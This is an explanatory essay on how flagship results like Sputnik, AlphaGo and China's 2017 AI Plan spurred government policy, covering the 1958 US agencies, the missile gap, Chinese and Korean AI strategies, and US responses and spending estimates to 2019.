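# Flagship AI results as "Sputnik moments" for national governments

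## What a Sputnik moment is and what Sputnik changed

A "Sputnik moment" is a public demonstration, usually by a rival, that convinces a government it is behind and must act. The phrase refers to the Soviet launch of the first artificial satellite, the 83.6-kilogram Sputnik 1, on 4 October 1957. According to the NASA monograph *NASA's Origins & the Dawn of the Space Age*, the satellite passed over the United States twice, unnoticed, before Radio Moscow announced it.

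Commentators now use the phrase "Sputnik moment" for artificial intelligence (AI). The investor Kai-Fu Lee used it to describe the effect on China of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Commentators disagreed about whether it fit the cheap and capable model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The columnist Fareed Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, thought the release was in some ways a bigger deal than Sputnik. Huw Roberts, in RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* (2025), saw little resemblance.

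Within a year of the launch, the US government had founded two agencies and passed an education law. On 7 November 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser. On 7 February 1958, the Department of Defense set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, today DARPA) with an initial appropriation of $520 million. DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* lists the agency's first fields of work as space technology, ballistic missile defence and solid propellants. Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on 29 July, and NASA opened on 1 October with 8,240 staff and about $340 million, by its own count.

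In between, on 2 September, he signed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. The House Committee on Education and Labor's report on the bill, *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (1958), estimated that it would cost $840 million over four years and another $230 million to wind down. That estimate included scholarships that Congress later struck out, but the public broadcaster WVIA (2007) also puts the act's cost at more than a billion dollars.

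Research and development spending by the Defense Department, NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission together rose from under $5 billion a year in 1959 to over $13 billion in 1964, and then levelled off. The 1964 figure was more than double the roughly $6 billion that would have been spent if the trend of 1955 to 1959 had continued. Sputnik explains only part of the difference, because President John F. Kennedy committed the country to a Moon landing in 1961, after the Soviets had put a man in orbit.

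### The alarm and the missile gap

The satellite itself was harmless, but the rocket that launched it frightened Americans. The Eisenhower Library's *Sputnik and Space Race* describes the common view that a country able to launch a satellite could probably also land nuclear missiles on American soil. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, declared that the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon". The fear had some basis. The Soviet Union had announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August, though many in the West had dismissed the announcement as propaganda. But a working rocket was still far from a force of missiles ready to fire, and the public debate largely ignored the difference.

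The alarm also took time to build. In *Sputnik Moments*, Roger Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, writes that it was fully grown two months after the launch. By then the Soviets had orbited a dog in the much heavier Sputnik 2, on 3 November. The failure of the first American attempt to launch a satellite, on 6 December, also helped make the Soviet success look so bad for the United States. The Vanguard rocket rose about a yard, fell back and exploded.

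Eisenhower was calmer, partly because he knew more. Intelligence analysts had told him in November 1956 that the Soviets could orbit a satellite from about November 1957, and U-2 spy planes had been photographing Soviet territory since 1956. He even saw an advantage for the spy satellites the United States was planning, because Sputnik crossed national borders and no government protested, which helped to establish that satellites were allowed to fly over other countries. On 8 October Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told him that the Russians had unintentionally done America "a good turn". The next day Eisenhower told reporters that the Soviets had put "one small ball in the air". He could not mention the U-2 photographs, because the flights were secret and illegal. Many people took his composure as a sign that he was out of touch, and the NASA history calls his failure to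 grasp the psychological side of the launch his greatest error in the affair.

The president did not have a clear picture of Soviet missile strength either. In December 1957 US intelligence expected the Soviets to have up to ten prototype ICBMs in service between mid-1958 and mid-1959. By August 1958 the forecast had grown to 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. The prospect of a Soviet lead on this scale became known as the "missile gap", a term that Kennedy, then a senator, was using by August 1958 and took into his presidential campaign. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear of a gap by boasting that missiles were coming off the assembly line like sausages.

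Historians and officials disagree about how far the administration believed its own estimates. Some popular accounts hold that senior officials always knew they were false. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* instead calls them reasonable but erroneous, says they were generally accepted, and describes both the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations as struggling to respond. The agency has an obvious interest in calling its own mistakes reasonable. But the U-2 had covered only part of the Soviet Union, so the Air Force could always argue that the missiles were in places no plane had flown over. Eisenhower seems to have had good grounds for doubt but no proof he could use, even in private, to settle the argument.

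Satellite photographs disproved the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. In February 1961 Kennedy's new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told Pentagon correspondents at a background briefing that there was no gap, or that if there was one it favoured the United States. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* treated the briefing as the new administration's first embarrassment. By September analysts estimated that the Soviets had no more than 25 ICBMs, and later counts are lower.

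By then the build-up was well under way. In late 1957 and early 1958 Eisenhower's government had sped up the Atlas, Titan and Polaris missiles and approved production of two competing medium-range missiles, Thor and Jupiter, although it had planned to choose between them. The correction of 1961 did not reverse this. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended that the fiscal 1963 budget include another 100 Minuteman missiles in hardened silos, 50 mobile ones, six Polaris submarines, 92 air-launched Skybolt missiles and 100 tanker aircraft, at a total purchase cost of $3.1 billion. McNamara had already told reporters that the gap did not exist. No one knows how many missiles the country would have bought without Sputnik, but the purchases clearly continued after the belief that had done so much to justify them was corrected. Lyndon Johnson, who had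 led the attack on Eisenhower's complacency as a senator, conceded as president in 1967, after describing what the satellite photographs had revealed, "We were building things we didn't need to build."

### What officials had proposed before the launch

Much of the response predated Sputnik, most clearly the education act. *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration* (Johanningmeier, 2012) traces the government's concern about a shortage of scientists and engineers to an interdepartmental committee that Eisenhower set up in 1953. The committee reported in 1955, and a presidential committee on the same shortage was meeting by May 1956. According to an account that STS Infrastructures quotes, the Senate had passed federal education funding in each of the previous three Congresses, but the House had let every bill die. Stewart McClure, a Senate committee clerk,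 then suggested calling the next one a defence bill. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center confirms that Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott of Alabama took up the idea and renamed their bill.

Elliott was already on the road holding hearings on education when the news came. His aide Mary Jolley recalled in WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms* that he wanted to hurry home: "This is our chance to do something."

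In the same months, Congress had a second education bill before it, which offered general federal money for teachers' salaries and school buildings. The main teachers' association backed it, but it never reached the floor of either house. *The NDEA and American Education* (Davis, 2011), a review of Wayne Urban's history of the act, attributes the difference to the narrower aims of the Hill and Elliott bill and to the bill's title, which Davis calls its greatest advantage. Davis also agrees with Urban that the act did little for science teaching in schools and far more for universities. Sputnik therefore helped pass a law that its sponsors had wanted for other reasons and that did little about the weakness people thought Sputnik had exposed.

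ARPA had fewer precursors. In 1954 a House subcommittee had recommended that the secretary of defense run a basic research programme from his own office, outside the Army, Navy and Air Force. Killian and other scientists had complained for years that the services handled new technology badly, but no agency had resulted. Neil McElroy, who became defense secretary five days after the launch, wanted a way to stop the three services fighting over space and missile defence in the winter of 1957, and the outcry gave him the chance to impose one. Even so, part of ARPA's early money was transferred from existing funds, and Van Atta, in *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery*, cites its first chief scientist's recollection that the staff understood their role in space to be temporary.

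NASA owed the most to the launch. The decision to have a civilian space agency was new, although most of NASA's staff and projects already existed. Eisenhower first publicly mentioned such an agency on 13 November 1957. Over the following months his advisers considered several homes for the space programme, including the Atomic Energy Commission, ARPA and the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a research body founded in 1915. They chose NACA, largely because creating a new agency would take too long. Some 8,000 of NASA's first 8,240 employees transferred from NACA. NASA's *65 Years Ago* gives NACA's annual budget as $100 million and NASA's appropriations at the end of 1958 as more than $330 million, but much of the increase came with projects that the armed forces had already started.

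### From demonstration to policy

The events of 1957 and 1958 followed five steps, each leading to the next: a demonstration, an interpretation of it, a policy window, a measure, and the rival's reply. Political scientists have names for several of these steps, which are useful for identifying where one step can fail to lead to the next.

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that pushes an issue up the political agenda. John Kingdon used the term in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), and Thomas Birkland developed it in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of how disasters affect policy. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, for instance, oil spills went from a specialist concern to an urgent one in Congress. Unlike an oil spill, Sputnik did no damage, and people had to work out what it implied. This difference matters for the AI cases, and it is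 why interpreting the event is a separate link in the chain. Eisenhower took Sputnik for a scientific feat with some propaganda value, Russell took it for proof of a weapon, and Killian's scientists took it as support for what they had been saying about basic research since the early 1950s.

Kingdon also introduced the idea of a policy window, a short period in which already prepared proposals can be adopted. In his account, problems, proposals and political moods develop more or less independently, and a window opens when they line up. Advocates therefore keep their solutions ready and wait for a problem to attach them to. McClure did this in his memo about the education bill. Similarly, Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on an oil pollution law, but passed one in 1990 after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The measure adopted therefore depends much more on whose proposal was ready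 than on what the event revealed.

The security dilemma helps explain the last link. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. John Herz named the idea in a 1950 article, and Robert Jervis developed it in 1978. Suppose a country that fears invasion doubles the garrison on its border. Its neighbour cannot tell whether the troops are there to defend or to attack, so it doubles its own garrison, and both countries end up poorer and no safer. The missile build-up fits this pattern, at least on the American side, because the United States armed against a force that the Soviets had mostly not built.

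A rival can also respond for reasons that have little to do with fear. According to Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race*, the outcry in the American press convinced the Soviets to go ahead with Sputnik 2. The NASA history describes that satellite as hastily prepared, which is consistent with this account. If the account is right, the alarm showed Moscow that spectacular launches were effective, and the second launch then deepened the alarm, without either side needing to feel threatened by the other's missiles.

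### How to tell whether a result caused a policy

ARPA, NASA and the education act all followed Sputnik, but the history of each shows that the timing is weak evidence that Sputnik caused them. The same problem arises with AI, since governments were already working on strategies and controls before most of the famous results. Three tests help determine whether an event caused a policy.

One test is whether work on the policy began after the result. NASA more or less passes. The education act fails, since its sponsors and the administration had both been working on the subject for years. Failing this test does not make the result irrelevant. A government may adopt an old proposal because of a new event, or give it more money than it would otherwise have got. In such cases, the passage or size of the measure needs explaining, rather than its origin.

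Another test is whether documents or officials name the result as a reason. The education act meets this test well, because McClure and Jolley both describe the launch as an opportunity their side used. But their testimony also shows the test's weakness, since people who want a law have every reason to cite whatever is frightening the public at the time. Private memoranda and minutes from the period should count for more than speeches, and memories also deserve some caution. For example, Davis recalls another senator, Ralph Yarborough, telling him that Yarborough himself had suggested putting "National Defense" in the act's title.

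The remaining test is to compare how equally exposed governments responded. If several governments saw the same result and had the same things to lose, but only one acted, then domestic factors probably explain why it did. Sputnik hardly allows this comparison, because no other government was in Washington's position. The nearest substitute is to compare the two education bills that went before the same Congress during the same scare, since one passed and the other failed. AI allows better comparisons, because governments everywhere can see a product launch on the same day. But they still differ in wealth, institutions and the size of their AI industries, so a difference in response may suggest a domestic cause but seldom proves it.

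The table lists the five AI results these tests apply to. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it.

| Result | Date | What it showed | Developer | Main governments that reacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | March 2016 and May 2017 | A program could beat the leading Go players Lee Sedol and Ke Jie | Google DeepMind (UK and US) | South Korea, China |
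| ChatGPT | November 2022 | A chatbot open to the public could write fluent text and code | OpenAI (US) | China, European Union, United Kingdom, United States |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | A cheap open-weight model could come close to the best American ones | DeepSeek (China) | United States, China |
| Claude Mythos | April 2026 | A model could find and exploit serious software flaws | Anthropic (US) | United States |
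| Kimi K3 | 2026 | A second Chinese developer could cause alarm in Washington | Moonshot AI (China) | United States |

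## AlphaGo and China's 2017 AI plan

DeepMind, a British company that Google bought in 2014, built the Go program AlphaGo. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top player, 3–0. On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 Plan), which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

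Kai-Fu Lee and others infer from this sequence that AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment. The match against Lee Sedol probably pushed AI up the Chinese government's agenda, but AI was already part of national policy before either match, and much of the Plan came from programmes that ministries had started earlier.

### The two matches

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround each other's. Kai-Fu Lee notes in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that the rules fit into nine sentences, yet the number of possible positions exceeds the number of atoms in the known universe. The chess computer Deep Blue had won largely because its hardware could generate and evaluate positions very fast, but that approach had failed in Go. Google DeepMind instead used deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from large amounts of data. DeepMind then had AlphaGo play thousands of games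 against versions of itself and learn from its mistakes.

None of this was specific to Go, so officials had some reason to treat a board game as evidence about AI in general. After the Seoul match, Google described the methods as general-purpose and hoped to use them on scientific and social problems, but added that a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities was still a long way off. The result also came early; DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) recalled on the match's tenth anniversary that many experts had expected it to take another decade.

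The audience in China was huge, but nobody seems to know its exact size. Kai-Fu Lee says 280 million Chinese viewers watched the five games against Lee Sedol. Google DeepMind puts the worldwide audience at over 200 million, which is consistent with his figure but doesn't confirm it. In the week of the match, Google reported only that tens of millions of people in China had watched live streams, and that a hashtag about the match had drawn 200 million page views on the social network Weibo.

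Go also means more in China than chess does in most Western countries. The Chinese invented Go more than 2,500 years ago, and it was one of the four arts that a scholar was expected to master. The Council on Foreign Relations describes it as a fixture of Chinese culture and strategic thinking, and reports that many of the country's leading computer scientists attended the matches. It also mattered that a Western company had built AlphaGo. American companies already dominated the internet in most of the world, and some observers took AlphaGo as a sign that Western companies would dominate AI too.

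The second match took place in Wuzhen, China, but most people in the country could not watch it live. Censors blocked Google's online broadcast of the first game on 23 May 2017. According to a notice that International Business Times quotes from the website China Digital Times, "no website, without exception, may carry a live stream", and the ban extended to text commentary. The Associated Press reporter Joe McDonald (2017) suggested that the media might have had orders to avoid mentioning Google, most of whose services China blocks. In another dispatch he called the reason unclear, since the government had let Google hold the event. Wounded national pride may also explain the ban. McDonald found that Chinese newspapers and websites still carried brief reports of the result, while a Reuters story in Fortune (2017) described the match as widely reported in local outlets and on social media.

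The censorship makes the second match a poor parallel to Sputnik. In 1957, alarm spread through the American press and Congress and put pressure on a president who did not share it, whereas in 2017 the Chinese government limited public attention to the match. If Ke Jie's defeat influenced policy, it probably did so through officials and their advisers, who could learn the result without a live stream.

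### What the Plan contained

The State Council set goals for three dates, each with a target for the industry's size. The figures below come from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

| By | Goal | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep in step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
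| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

The sums are targets for gross output, not budgets, according to Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), a study from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Gross output is everything an industry sells to final customers and to other industries. One trillion yuan was about $150 billion at the time. A market research firm had put the core industry's output at 10 billion yuan in 2016 and expected about 15 billion in 2017, so the 2020 target required tenfold growth in three years. Ding cautions that the State Council may have started from a different estimate, and that the line between "core" and "related" industries is fuzzy. For example, a smart car counts as related, while the computer vision inside it may count as core.

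The Plan called AI a new focus of international competition and said that the major developed countries had made it a national strategy. It acknowledged that China was behind. The country lacked high-end chips and major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, and it had far too few top researchers. But the Plan also spent many pages on domestic uses, such as care for an ageing population, crowded cities, pollution, courts and the early detection of threats to "social stability". In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), an analysis by the Plan's translators, Rogier Creemers argues that the Chinese leadership cared mainly about these domestic problems and that it would be a mistake to read the document as a ploy for world domination.

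To reach the goals, the State Council relied on industrial policy, meaning the use of government money, procurement, infrastructure or rules to build up a chosen industry. One large new research project would cover basic theory and shared technologies, and the government would adjust existing national programmes on chips, brain science, supercomputing and robotics to support it. Universities were to create AI departments and enrol more graduate students, and recruitment schemes such as the Thousand Talents plan were to attract leading scientists from abroad. Small companies and start-ups would get tax breaks. The government would open up public data, build industrial parks, encourage firms to buy foreign companies and add AI courses to primary and secondary schools. It also planned laws, ethical norms and safety assessments for AI, which the plan's translators thought unusually foresighted.

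Creemers was less impressed by the Plan as a programme. Unlike the Moon landing, which had one simple objective, the Plan was in his view like a list of wishes for Santa, with little on how to achieve them except by spending money. He thinks some passages were included only to soothe rival parts of the bureaucracy.

The Plan's military passages are short but explicit. One of its six main tasks was "military-civilian integration", under which research institutes, universities, companies and military suppliers would coordinate regularly and pass AI technology between the civilian and military sectors in both directions. The armed forces were to use AI in command and decision-making, "military deduction" (the translators' term, roughly meaning war-gaming) and equipment. National defence was also among the fields where AI was to be widely used by 2025. The passages don't specify numbers of weapons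 or a particular enemy, but the plan to pass civilian advances to the Chinese military gave foreign defence ministries an obvious reason to pay attention.

### Who was to carry it out

The State Council sent *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) to every provincial government and ministry, with the instruction "please carefully implement" in the covering notice. The Ministry of Science and Technology had day-to-day responsibility for the plan and was to house an implementation office and consult a committee of expert advisers.

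China soon had both an AI office and a "national team" of companies. According to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), 15 other agencies took part in the office, including three organisations from the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The science ministry named four companies to the team and gave each a field to lead: Baidu got self-driving vehicles, Alibaba city management, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek speech recognition. All four were already working in those fields. New America judged that the government was benefiting from a surge of private investment, and that officials seemed keen to take credit for it.

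Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Chengdu and Wuhan soon issued their own AI plans, as did provinces including Guangdong and Jiangsu. Tianjin had already announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council published the national plan. Ding uses examples like this to argue against the idea that a single central authority set Chinese AI policy.

The ministries were competing as well. A May 2016 AI plan had put four agencies in charge of developing the industry: the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy. The 2017 Plan placed the implementation office in the science ministry and did not mention the other three. In the translators' analysis, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster conclude that the Plan was "clearly driven" by the science ministry, which was losing influence and tied AI to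 almost every programme it ran. If they are right, the Plan was partly the ministry's attempt to stay important, which had little to do with AlphaGo's match in Seoul.

### The evidence that AlphaGo mattered

Kai-Fu Lee gives the best-known version of the Sputnik claim. He writes that China "plunged into an artificial intelligence fever" after Lee Sedol's defeat, and notes that the Plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie resigned his last game. Kai-Fu Lee runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing, so he saw the excitement up close and also had a stake in it. His claim is narrower than many people who repeat it think. He concedes that the reaction did not quite match America's in 1957, and he says AlphaGo energized the Chinese technology community, with the government as one participant among several.

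According to Ding's account of a New York Times article, two professors who had advised the government on the Plan called AlphaGo's mastery of Go a "Sputnik moment" that made officials immediately reconsider their AI strategy. Quartz, summarising the same article, wrote only that the Go defeats "played a role" in the government's ambitions. The professors were in a good position to know, but the newspaper did not name them, and they spoke when the Plan came out, more than a year after the match in Seoul.

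The best contemporary evidence comes from the military. In April 2016, within weeks of Lee Sedol's defeat, researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission took part in a workshop on what the match implied for command and decision-making. The published summary had the match in its title. Elsa Kania, an analyst of the PLA whom Ding cites, told a US congressional commission that the Chinese military expected AI to change the character of warfare.

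The PLA's interest in AI also predated AlphaGo. In 2014 the US Department of Defense announced its "Third Offset", a strategy for keeping a technological lead over rival militaries. Chinese defence analysts followed it closely, and according to Ding the PLA responded by putting more money into AI. The workshop shows that the match gave military thinkers a vivid example to argue from, but it does much less to explain why a civilian ministry wrote an industrial plan fifteen months later.

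The public reaction is easier to document. According to figures from a Chinese institute, cited by Ding, searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, had their biggest spike of 2016 right after AlphaGo's victory. Officials could therefore expect public interest when they talked about AI. But searches also jumped in October 2016, when the Obama administration published its first report on AI.

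### The policies that came before the Plan

Several Chinese and American documents fed into the Plan, and their order matters.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2015 | China issues "Made in China 2025", covering robots, chips and smart manufacturing |
| July 2015 | The "Internet Plus" action plan includes support for AI companies and services |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Three Chinese agencies publish a robotics plan; the PLA researchers discuss the match |
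| May 2016 | The NDRC and three other agencies issue a three-year "Internet Plus" AI plan |
| July 2016 | The government lists 15 science "megaprojects" for 2030, without AI |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes two documents on AI policy and research |
| February 2017 | China adds "AI 2.0" as a sixteenth megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council completes the Plan on the 8th and releases it on the 20th |

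The May 2016 plan already aimed for an AI market worth hundreds of billions of yuan, the same order of magnitude as the later targets for 2020 and 2025. Also in 2016, a plan for strategic industries, issued under the 13th Five-Year Plan (the national economic plan for 2016 to 2020), ranked AI sixth among 69 tasks for the central government. The Chinese Academy of Engineering proposed "AI 2.0", a broad increase in research and education, which gained access to substantial funding when the government made it a megaproject. The Plan adopted much of the proposal's content. Kania identifies "swarm intelligence", "cross-media intelligence" and several of the Plan's other research priorities as AI 2.0 technologies. Pan Yunhe, a member of the same academy, later led the Plan's advisory committee.

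Ding concludes from this record that Chinese AI policy predated the Plan, and that the Plan formalised existing work and made clear that AI was now a national priority. The AI megaproject followed the model of a fifteen-year science plan that the State Council issued in 2006, which included sixteen megaprojects and research funding of around 500 billion yuan.

American policy may have prompted the Chinese Plan as much as the AlphaGo match did. The White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and a national research strategy in October 2016, followed by a report on automation and the economy in December. Ding cites analysts who noticed similarities between these documents and the Plan, and who suspected that its drafters knew them well. He warns that their inference could be "mirror-imaging", or assuming that a rival reacts to events as one would oneself. But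 the Plan's opening pages are consistent with American influence, since they refer to the strategies of the major developed countries and do not mention Go.

### Did the matches cause the Plan?

Ke Jie's defeat cannot have been the origin of the Plan. The text, which covers subjects from quantum computing to smart fisheries, was completed only about six weeks after the first game in Wuzhen, and AI had been a megaproject since February. The South China Morning Post's *'Made in China 2025'* nevertheless credits the 3–0 result with spurring China to begin a state-directed effort to catch up. The match could at most have affected the Plan's reception or prompted a few late changes.

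Lee Sedol's defeat in March 2016 is a more plausible trigger. Most of the earlier policies cited as evidence of continuity, including the May 2016 plan, came after the match, so they do not rule it out as the trigger for the whole series. The 2015 documents do count against it. "Internet Plus" already included AI eight months before the match, and the May 2016 plan extended that initiative. Four agencies also had to agree on the May plan, and they would have had to do so quickly if they had started only in mid-March.

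The megaprojects are even harder to reconcile with an "immediate" change of strategy. Four months after AlphaGo's victory, the government announced a list of fifteen technologies of national importance that did not include AI. It added AI in February 2017, four months after the American reports. Officials may have finished the original list before the match, and February may have been their first chance to correct it. Even in that case, the government took almost a year to respond to the match.

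Statements by officials and documents provide some evidence that the AlphaGo match helped motivate the Plan, but the evidence is limited. The PLA workshop cited the match but was on a different subject, the professors who cited it are anonymous, and the Plan does not mention it. None of this is as strong as the testimony of congressional staff in 1957, who described using Sputnik to rescue an education bill. Similar memoranda from Chinese ministries, if they exist, would do much to settle whether the match influenced the Plan.

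South Korea offers a comparison because the match took place in its capital and the loser was its own champion. On 14 March 2016, with one game still to play, the trade and industry ministry met experts from companies and universities and promised to raise annual research funding for AI in robots, self-driving cars and drones from 13 billion to 20 billion won. ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* reports this promise and says the science ministry was also speeding up its work on an "intelligent information society" and supporting a new AI research institute. Soon afterwards the government pledged 1 trillion won ($840 million) over five years, and President Park Geun-hye announced a council to overhaul research policy, according to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*.

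The link to the match is much clearer in South Korea than in China. The World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* states that the science ministry set out its AI strategy in response to the public attention that followed Lee Sedol's defeat. Even so, the ministry had begun some of the work before the match and then sped it up. The research institute opened in October 2016, and Sung and Hwang's *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies* (2017) records that the government issued a long-term plan on 27 December.

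A year after the match, its effects in South Korea looked modest. In the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal*, the economist Park Dae-keun said that investing in AI had become a popular government catchphrase since the match, while Kim Yeoung-hwan, a computing professor, saw little real change. Government spending on AI did grow over time. The South Korean government's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) earmarked 1.7 trillion won for data, networks and AI in the 2020 budget, 50% more than the year before. The government proposed 10 trillion won for AI in 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Budget Set at 10 Trillion Won for 2026*. It would be rash to credit AlphaGo with the increase, because the two figures cover different categories and the 2026 budget came ten years and several presidents after the match.

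South Korea therefore shows that losing at Go could prompt a government to act. But other governments acted too. Japan launched an AI strategy council in April 2016 and started on an industrial roadmap that November, according to a list compiled by SPRi, a South Korean software policy institute, which also includes the American reports of October and December. The American case is the most useful, because the government produced its reports even though, as Kai-Fu Lee himself observes, most people in the United States barely noticed the match. Deep learning was advancing quickly and companies were investing in it, and officials in many countries could see this without the match.

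China would very probably have had a national AI strategy by about 2017 or 2018 without AlphaGo. The match may have brought it forward and helped the science ministry make AI a priority at the highest level of government. Kingdon's policy window fits this better than the idea of a government shocked into action, because proposals were already available, AI was suddenly getting wide attention, and a ministry that stood to gain connected the two. It is harder to say what led to the goal of leading the world by 2030. South Korea, where the match was played, began with a research institute and a five-year fund, while China, which had a history of megaprojects and long-range targets, took the same approach to AI.

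### The money behind the targets

The Plan's section on resources contains no spending total. Under it, officials were to make full use of existing funds and attract private investment, with the market playing the dominant part. The output targets therefore reveal very little about what the state intended to spend, because the size of the subsidy alone would not determine whether the industry reached 1 trillion yuan.

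The available spending figures for the period are piecemeal. Ding lists 2.78 billion yuan for smart manufacturing from one central fund in 2016, and 5.28 billion yuan in the 2017 infrastructure budget for "Internet Plus" and projects in emerging industries. Both categories are much broader than AI, and both allocations date from before or around the time of the Plan. He also reports that government guidance funds, which local governments and state-owned companies set up to invest in private firms, had put more than $1 billion into Chinese start-ups, with a growing share going to healthcare and AI.

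The number of announcements grew after July 2017, but they are a poor measure of actual spending. A development zone in Wuhan set up a fund of 200 million yuan a year for recruitment and innovation. Beijing announced a large AI park in its Mentougou district, but New America could find no major resources behind it. Ding also mentions a cynical view that megaprojects merely repackage programmes ministries already run. By comparison, Alibaba alone promised $15 billion in October 2017 for research in AI and related fields, including quantum computing.

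These figures can't be added together to give a total for state spending, because some are one-year budgets, others are funds with no stated end date, and money promised by a city may include private capital or may never be paid out. China plainly set itself very large targets, but those targets don't show how much it actually spent after 2017. American readers sometimes confused the two. In July 2017, Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) compared the Plan with the roughly $1 billion a year that the US government was spending on unclassified AI research, and inferred that China would spend several times as much.

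## How the United States answered China's plan, 2017 to 2022

The 2017 Plan alarmed Americans much as AlphaGo had alarmed some Chinese officials, although it demonstrated no new technology. In it, the Chinese government admitted to being behind and set dates for catching up. Over the next five years, the US government made AI a research priority, set up a commission on AI and national security, subsidised chip factories and stopped sales of the best AI chips to China. The Plan helped motivate these measures, but the most important ones also had other causes, and Americans often overestimated the Plan's funding.

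### The first reactions

The Trump administration, which was trying to cut government spending on science, did little at first. In July 2017, Axios described the American response as mostly hand-wringing. The alarm came from defence and technology circles instead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* identifies the Plan as the source of American fears of losing such a race. An early example was a sponsored article in The Atlantic, in which the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS ranked the AI contest at least as high as the space race.

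Eric Schmidt, who had run Google for a decade, cited the Plan as proof that China threatened to overtake the United States. Senior military leaders used it as evidence that the country was falling behind in this century's "space race", according to MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018).

Some of the alarm was about China's spending. In 2018 the Air Force general VeraLinn Jamieson estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, acknowledged that China did not publish a total but put government spending "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars" (CNAS, 2019).

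### The American AI Initiative

On 11 February 2019, President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Initiative. It directed agencies that fund research to treat AI as a priority, share more government data and computing power with researchers, and favour AI in existing fellowship programmes. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), provided no new money. Agencies were to budget whatever amount was "appropriate for this prioritization", if Congress provided it.

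The order does not mention China either, only "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". It opens by calling the United States the world leader in AI, which suggests that the government was not convinced it was behind. The clearest sign of concern about a rival is an instruction to officials to write an action plan within 120 days for protecting American AI technology. They could classify the plan.

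Civilian agencies raised their AI research budgets after the order. According to Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021), they requested $973.5 million for fiscal 2020, received about $1.1 billion, and budgeted $1.5 billion for 2021. The White House first published such a total in September 2019, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth the order caused.

### What China was actually spending

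The Plan's output targets and announcements by Chinese cities were easy to mistake for budgets. In 2018 Tianjin announced a $15 billion AI fund, which American commentators compared with yearly federal spending on AI research. Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, point out that the Tianjin figure did not appear to be annual, to cover only research, to come from the central government or to be an actual outlay. They add that such uneven comparisons had in some cases alarmed US policymakers.

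The first careful estimate of China's public spending on AI research and development came in December 2019 from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) started from the finance ministry's figures for 2018, which put civilian research and development spending at 436.7 billion yuan. Using data from two large funding programmes, they estimated that AI received 1 to 3% of the spending on basic research and 3 to 10% of the spending on applied research and development, which gave a civilian total of $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion.

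Acharya and Arnold had much less evidence on military research. They assumed that the ministry's unexplained science spending was military, that 60% of it went to research and development, and that AI's share was between 1 and 10%. This gave at most $2.7 billion. They meant all these figures only to help establish an order of magnitude. They had low to moderate confidence that China's public investment in AI was a few billion dollars a year, but more confidence that it was not tens of billions. By their estimates, China was spending about as much as the United States planned to spend in fiscal 2020.

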